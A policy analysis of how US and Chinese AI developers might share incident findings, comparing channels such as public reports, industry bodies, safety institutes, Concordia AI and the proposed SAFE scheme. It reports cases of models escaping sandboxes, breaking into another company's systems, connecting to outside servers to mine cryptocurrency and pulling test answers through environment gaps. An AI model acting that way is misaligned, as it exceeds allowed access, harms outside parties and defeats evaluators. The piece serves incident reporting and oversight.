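Hugging Face had trouble investigating the intrusion because commercial AI tools refused to analyse the attacker's code. The Next Web's *A Chinese model saved Hugging Face* reports that the tools' safety filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers. The model reviewed more than 17,000 actions and helped contain the intrusion. Hugging Face did not need a channel to Z.ai because Z.ai had already published the model's weights.

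Similar cases have been reported. In March, developers affiliated with Alibaba found one of their models trying to mine cryptocurrency after it had connected to an outside server without permission, according to ChinaTechNews' *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026). The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists other cases from the same summer involving models from Anthropic, Google and Moonshot. Developers in both countries therefore have findings to share, which should make an exchange easier to defend at home.

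### Summary, test method and flaw

A company can share findings like these in parts, so the table divides each one into a public summary, the method others would need to repeat the test, and any undisclosed security flaw.

| Part | MiniMax's M4 | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | The model escaped a sandbox and attacked its developer's systems | Models left a hacking test and broke into another company |
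| Test method | The tasks, the sandbox's design and what counted as an escape | The challenge, the limits on network access and the monitoring |
| Undisclosed flaw | Any unrepaired weakness that M4 used, and flaws it found in open-source code | Any unrepaired weakness that the models used |

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025) offer a way to judge which parts are safe to share, based on four risks. Cooperation could advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a hostile partner an opportunity to do harm. They conclude that rivals can cooperate more safely on shared protocols and verification (ways of checking claims about an AI system) than on evaluations and infrastructure.

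Public summaries fit best under protocols. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries agree on what counts as an AI incident and what a report should contain. Such an agreement mostly codifies what both sides already know, so it reveals little. With a common form, MiniMax and OpenAI might both have stated how the model got out, how long it took anyone to notice and what the company changed afterwards. Readers could then compare the two cases, which is hard to do now.

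Sharing test methods is more difficult. A scored set of hacking challenges gives a target to any developer that wants to make its model better at hacking, and the techniques for drawing out a model's best performance can also improve the model. But according to Bucknall and colleagues, evaluating the systems that monitor and control a model does not seem to carry the same risks. This helps a good deal because both findings are partly about containment. MiniMax could explain how it checks a sandbox for leaks without sharing its hacking challenges.

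An undisclosed flaw is the riskiest part to share, since the recipient could use it immediately. Bucknall and colleagues similarly would share general standards for protecting model weights, but nothing that reveals weaknesses in existing security.

Their paper concerns joint research, not incident reports, and it assesses the risks of cooperation without trying to compare the benefits, so it can't be used to decide whether a particular warning is worth sending. It does describe a helpful precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. This was possible because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Much advice on containing AI agents is at least as simple as those early designs.

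### Public release

A Chinese developer can already learn a lot about the Hugging Face break-in without anyone's permission. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is more than 30 pages long and includes a section on the key technical events. It argues that the guardrails OpenAI uses in its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI plans to restrict network access across its research systems, confine running code more tightly, test its security automatically and monitor its models' written reasoning. A security team at DeepSeek could check its own test environment against that list.

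The press accounts of M4 offer an American developer much less. They appeared quickly, and Antipov (2026) had already covered the story for Russian readers on 4 December in *Китайская MiniMax создала настолько опасный ИИ, что он атаковал собственных разработчиков*. Ma describes the kinds of steps M4 took and mentions the company's response, but does not say how often the model succeeded or what MiniMax fixed. American developers would gain more from learning which defences failed than from hearing that a capable model can escape a sandbox, which the Hugging Face break-in had already shown.

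The encryption results are easier for outsiders to assess than the sandbox escape. AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that M4 broke several algorithms submitted to NIST, the US standards agency. A cryptographer anywhere can use a written description of the attack to check whether an algorithm is broken. An escape from MiniMax's sandbox depends on how MiniMax built it, so a description alone is much weaker evidence.

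Outside testers can also do some of this work when a model is public. In August, The Next Web (2026) described tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in which the model took answers from the internet through gaps in the test environment. The testers recommended blocking network access by default, allowing only a few necessary connections, and checking what the model did as well as its final answer. That advice would help OpenAI as much as Moonshot, and neither company had to approve it.

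Public release therefore works well for summaries and fairly well for methods, but not for unrepaired flaws.

### The AIIA and the FMF

MiniMax signed the AIIA's commitments, so it could take the M4 finding to the alliance first. CAICT could then warn other Chinese developers, although the industry had no mechanism for this at the start of the year. For the warning to reach Anthropic, someone at the AIIA would also need authority to send it abroad, and someone at the FMF would need authority to accept it. There is no sign that anyone at either body has that authority. CAICT would probably also remove details that could embarrass MiniMax, and Anthropic might receive little more than it could read in the news.

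OpenAI has a much better domestic channel. It could give the other five FMF members a full account of the Hugging Face break-in, including the flaws, because the case fits two of the FMF's categories (vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities). Under the FMF's rules, though, the account would stay with those five companies, so DeepSeek would receive none of it.

Hugging Face, the victim, is not an FMF member either. It worked directly with OpenAI, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation in the investigation, Axios reported. Evidently, companies can talk without a shared organisation after one company's agents break into the other's systems. An American company whose agent broke into Alibaba would have an equally good reason to contact Alibaba directly.

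### CnAISDA and foreign safety institutes

MiniMax plans to offer M4's restricted capabilities to a small number of Chinese research institutions. If one of them belonged to CnAISDA, it could study the model's behaviour and develop a test for that behaviour. The test would not have to involve MiniMax's own systems.

The Shanghai AI Lab already publishes work of this kind. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues assessed 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier MiniMax model. They tested in 32 simulated environments whether a model could carry out a cyberattack by itself. They also proposed a way to strengthen a system by having one AI attack it and another defend it over repeated rounds. A safety institute in Britain or the United States could try either method on its own models.

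The scores become outdated faster than the methods. Liu and colleagues included only models available by 31 January 2026, and found that these consistently failed hacking challenges that required long planning. By December, MiniMax was reporting that M4 could combine several flaws into one attack. A partner that received only the February scores would have underestimated the risk by the end of the year.

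In the Hugging Face case, a Western institute could pass on methods that OpenAI had already published, but it would need the company's agreement to share unpublished details. Institutes can also share their own experience. Britain's AI Security Institute published an incident report, cited by the German Marshall Fund, about an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during the institute's own cyber tests. Without needing any company's consent, its staff could explain to the Shanghai AI Lab how they changed their test environment afterwards.

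This route suits test methods best, since an institute rarely knows what went wrong inside the developer.

### The government channel

M4's behaviour would be a poor fit for the planned US–China channel because the attack seems to have harmed nobody outside MiniMax. China's government might still want to know about M4, but it would have no reason to alert Washington under Karson and Koh's proposed definition of an incident.

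The Hugging Face break-in comes closer. Chinese companies publish their models on the platform, which has users around the world. If OpenAI's agents had planted something harmful in a Chinese model, Beijing would have needed to know within hours. An alert could have listed the affected files so that people could stop downloading them. The break-in apparently did not go that far, and OpenAI and Hugging Face contained it without help from either government.

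### Concordia AI as a go-between

Representatives of Concordia AI visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco in October 2026 and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. Maxwell (2026) summarises Politico's report on the visit in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*. Concordia also met technology companies in New York and Washington. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted. Anthropic did not respond to requests for comment.

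Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, and Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees its international work, said the talks covered Chinese research, safety concerns and a possible coordinated slowdown in AI development. According to Ng, the Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. These questions are about intentions, and Maxwell mentions no exchange of incident findings.

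Even so, Concordia could be useful for the M4 case. It knows the Chinese companies, runs its own tests and has met the people at OpenAI who would understand the results. It could ask MiniMax which parts of the test method the company was willing to release, then explain them to American engineers and answer their questions. Much of a finding's practical value comes from such follow-up discussion, which engineers could not get from a news article.

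Concordia has no known mandate to represent Chinese developers, and it cannot offer them the protection of the FMF's agreement. The Chinese limits on sharing undisclosed flaws and the American limits on exporting unpublished technology would also apply to its exchanges. These exchanges are politically sensitive too, since Republican lawmakers have reportedly begun investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI. A briefing on public research is safe for both sides, but a regular exchange of private reports would attract much more suspicion.

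### The routes compared

The table sets the routes against the five questions about a possible counterpart.

| Route | Who holds the finding? | Confidential? | Who may speak? | May it go abroad? | Can the recipient check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | The developer | No | The developer | Yes | Partly |
| AIIA to FMF | Individual members | Within the FMF only | No one with a clear mandate | Depends on the content | Flaws yes, accidents rarely |
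| CnAISDA to a safety institute | The institution that ran the test | By private agreement | Each institution for itself | Usually, for test methods | Yes, with the same model and test |
| Government channel | Officials, if a company tells them | Presumably | Officials | If both governments agree | Rarely without technical data |
| Concordia AI | Concordia, for its own tests | Informally | Concordia, for itself only | Within the same legal limits | Yes, if it shares the test |

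None of these routes suits an undisclosed flaw that affects a developer in the other country. The best option is usually to tell whoever maintains the faulty software, which the rules in both countries allow to some extent. If M4 found a flaw in an open-source program that Google uses, MiniMax could send the details to the program's maintainers. Google would then get the fix when everyone else does, without dealing with MiniMax.

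This works only for flaws in shared software. A weakness in how MiniMax set up its own sandbox involves no outside supplier. MiniMax would have to decide whether to describe the weakness, and by then sharing the repaired setup would be more useful.

### SAFE

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a proposed scheme for reporting incidents that involve AI agents, comes closer than any existing body to what the two cases require. Its sponsor, the Open Secure AI Alliance, launched in late July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face break-in. On 4 August, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presented the draft for public comment. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped write the draft. By then the alliance had more than 120 members.

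The draft models SAFE on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets people report problems confidentially so that the whole industry can learn from them. SAFE would collect reports of incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them. It could also publish reusable tests and detection rules. The Linux Foundation wants no single company or part of the industry to control the findings.

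Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the incidents members would have to report, including certain near misses and cases where an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so. A belief that the environment was only a simulation would not excuse a company from reporting.

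Members would follow a timetable:

- They would notify affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive gives a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of data.
- Within four business days they would send SAFE an initial confidential report.
- Within 30 days they would publish a preliminary factual report, where security, legal and investigative limits allow.
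- Within 90 days they would explain what they had repaired.

They would also keep the evidence, including the prompts, a record of the agent's actions and its permissions. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA compared the software around an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder.

The Hugging Face break-in clearly meets these criteria. But OpenAI would have had no duty to report it, because it had not joined the alliance when the draft came out. Neither had Anthropic. Hugging Face had joined and could have reported the incident as the victim. Two FMF members belong to the alliance. Microsoft was a founding member, and Amazon joined on the day the draft came out, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

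The M4 case is less clear because the model attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure. The incident may count only as a near miss unless the outside machine belonged to someone else. A near miss would still be worth collecting, because the next model to do this might reach another company's systems.

The draft lacks an important formal protection for companies that report potentially damaging details about themselves. Julien Soriano of NVIDIA told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. Enthusiasm for a draft is weak evidence that companies will share, though, because their lawyers may feel differently when they have to describe an actual break-in within four days.

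### Could Chinese companies join SAFE?

Nothing in the published terms seems to exclude Chinese companies. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invites "industry, researchers, and government partners" and states no rule about nationality. But The Next Web found German and South Korean companies among the 37 founding members and no Chinese ones. Z.ai was absent even though its model had helped Hugging Face, and The Next Web reported that Z.ai had not been invited.

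Chinese companies already belong to other organisations under the Linux Foundation, so membership is possible in practice. Huawei and Lenovo joined its Agentic AI Foundation (2026) in February. Alibaba followed in August, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also members, according to TelecomTV's *Linux Foundation announces the formation of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF)*. The Linux Foundation has also announced that Alibaba Cloud and the chip designer Cambricon have seats on the board of the foundation behind PyTorch, a widely used AI software library.

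These precedents are encouraging but only partly relevant. The other foundations mainly develop open software and standards, and export rules generally do not cover published material. SAFE's initial reports would be confidential, so if Z.ai joined, an American member could not assume it was free to show Z.ai the technical details. Sharing them with Alibaba would be legally easier.

The alliance also has political reasons to be cautious about inviting Z.ai. It is asking the US government to treat open models as useful for defence while that government is considering measures against Chinese ones. An invitation would be fair, since Z.ai's model helped Hugging Face, but it would give the alliance's opponents an easy argument.

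A Chinese member would also face its own government's rules. If an Alibaba agent broke into a supplier's system, Alibaba could warn the supplier at once. Any report that Chinese rules required would be due within hours or within two days, before SAFE's four-day report, and Alibaba might have to leave any undisclosed flaw out of the SAFE report. The confidential stage would therefore add less than for an American member.

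The public report after 30 days could be more useful. It would be legal to read anywhere, and Chinese members would commit to publishing facts about incidents on a schedule, which the AIIA's commitments do not require. Chinese companies could also adopt the timetable without joining. Bucknall and colleagues would call this coordination, in which parties pursue a common goal separately, rather than collaboration, in which they work on it together. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, similarly favours "AI safety in parallel" as a modest, pragmatic approach.

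SAFE was still a draft when the alliance invited comments in August and September, so it is too early to judge whether companies will follow it. If OpenAI, Anthropic and the leading Chinese developers all stay out, it will collect reports mostly from companies that use AI agents rather than from those that build the most advanced models.

### Checking what a rival reports

American readers of the public accounts of M4 have to take MiniMax's word for what happened, and Chinese readers have to take OpenAI's. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) considers how the two countries could check such claims. The Safe AI Forum published the paper, which has Chinese and Western authors, on 24 November. It recommends turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims and discusses three complementary ways to check them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

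The M4 case shows why a claim's wording matters. An engineer could check whether "MiniMax tested these exact weights for sandbox escape before releasing them", but not whether "MiniMax handles dangerous models responsibly". Under the oversight route, an outside evaluator could inspect the test records. The proof route might use cryptographic evidence that a particular model produced a particular result, which would let MiniMax keep the weights private. The infrastructure route could include data-centre hardware that records which programs ran and when.

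Shih and colleagues caution that these mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. Bucknall and colleagues warn that verification can itself create risks, because inspectors could learn sensitive details about a data centre's security and a partner could build a hidden weakness into a jointly developed system. They suggest developing such tools openly and paying people who find faults in them.

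Past accidents are harder to verify than test results because nobody can rerun them exactly. To convince a Chinese official that its agents had acted without instructions, OpenAI would need to show a reliable record of what the agents did and what staff had asked of them. The evidence that SAFE wants members to keep could provide that record. But it would also contain the details that companies least want a rival to see, so a neutral evaluator would probably have to examine it for both sides.

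M4 may soon be easier to check. If MiniMax releases the weights, an American developer could run the model in its own sandbox and see whether it escapes. An escape would show the developer exactly what to repair, but a failed attempt would prove little, because MiniMax has restricted some of the public version's abilities and the developer's sandbox might be more secure.
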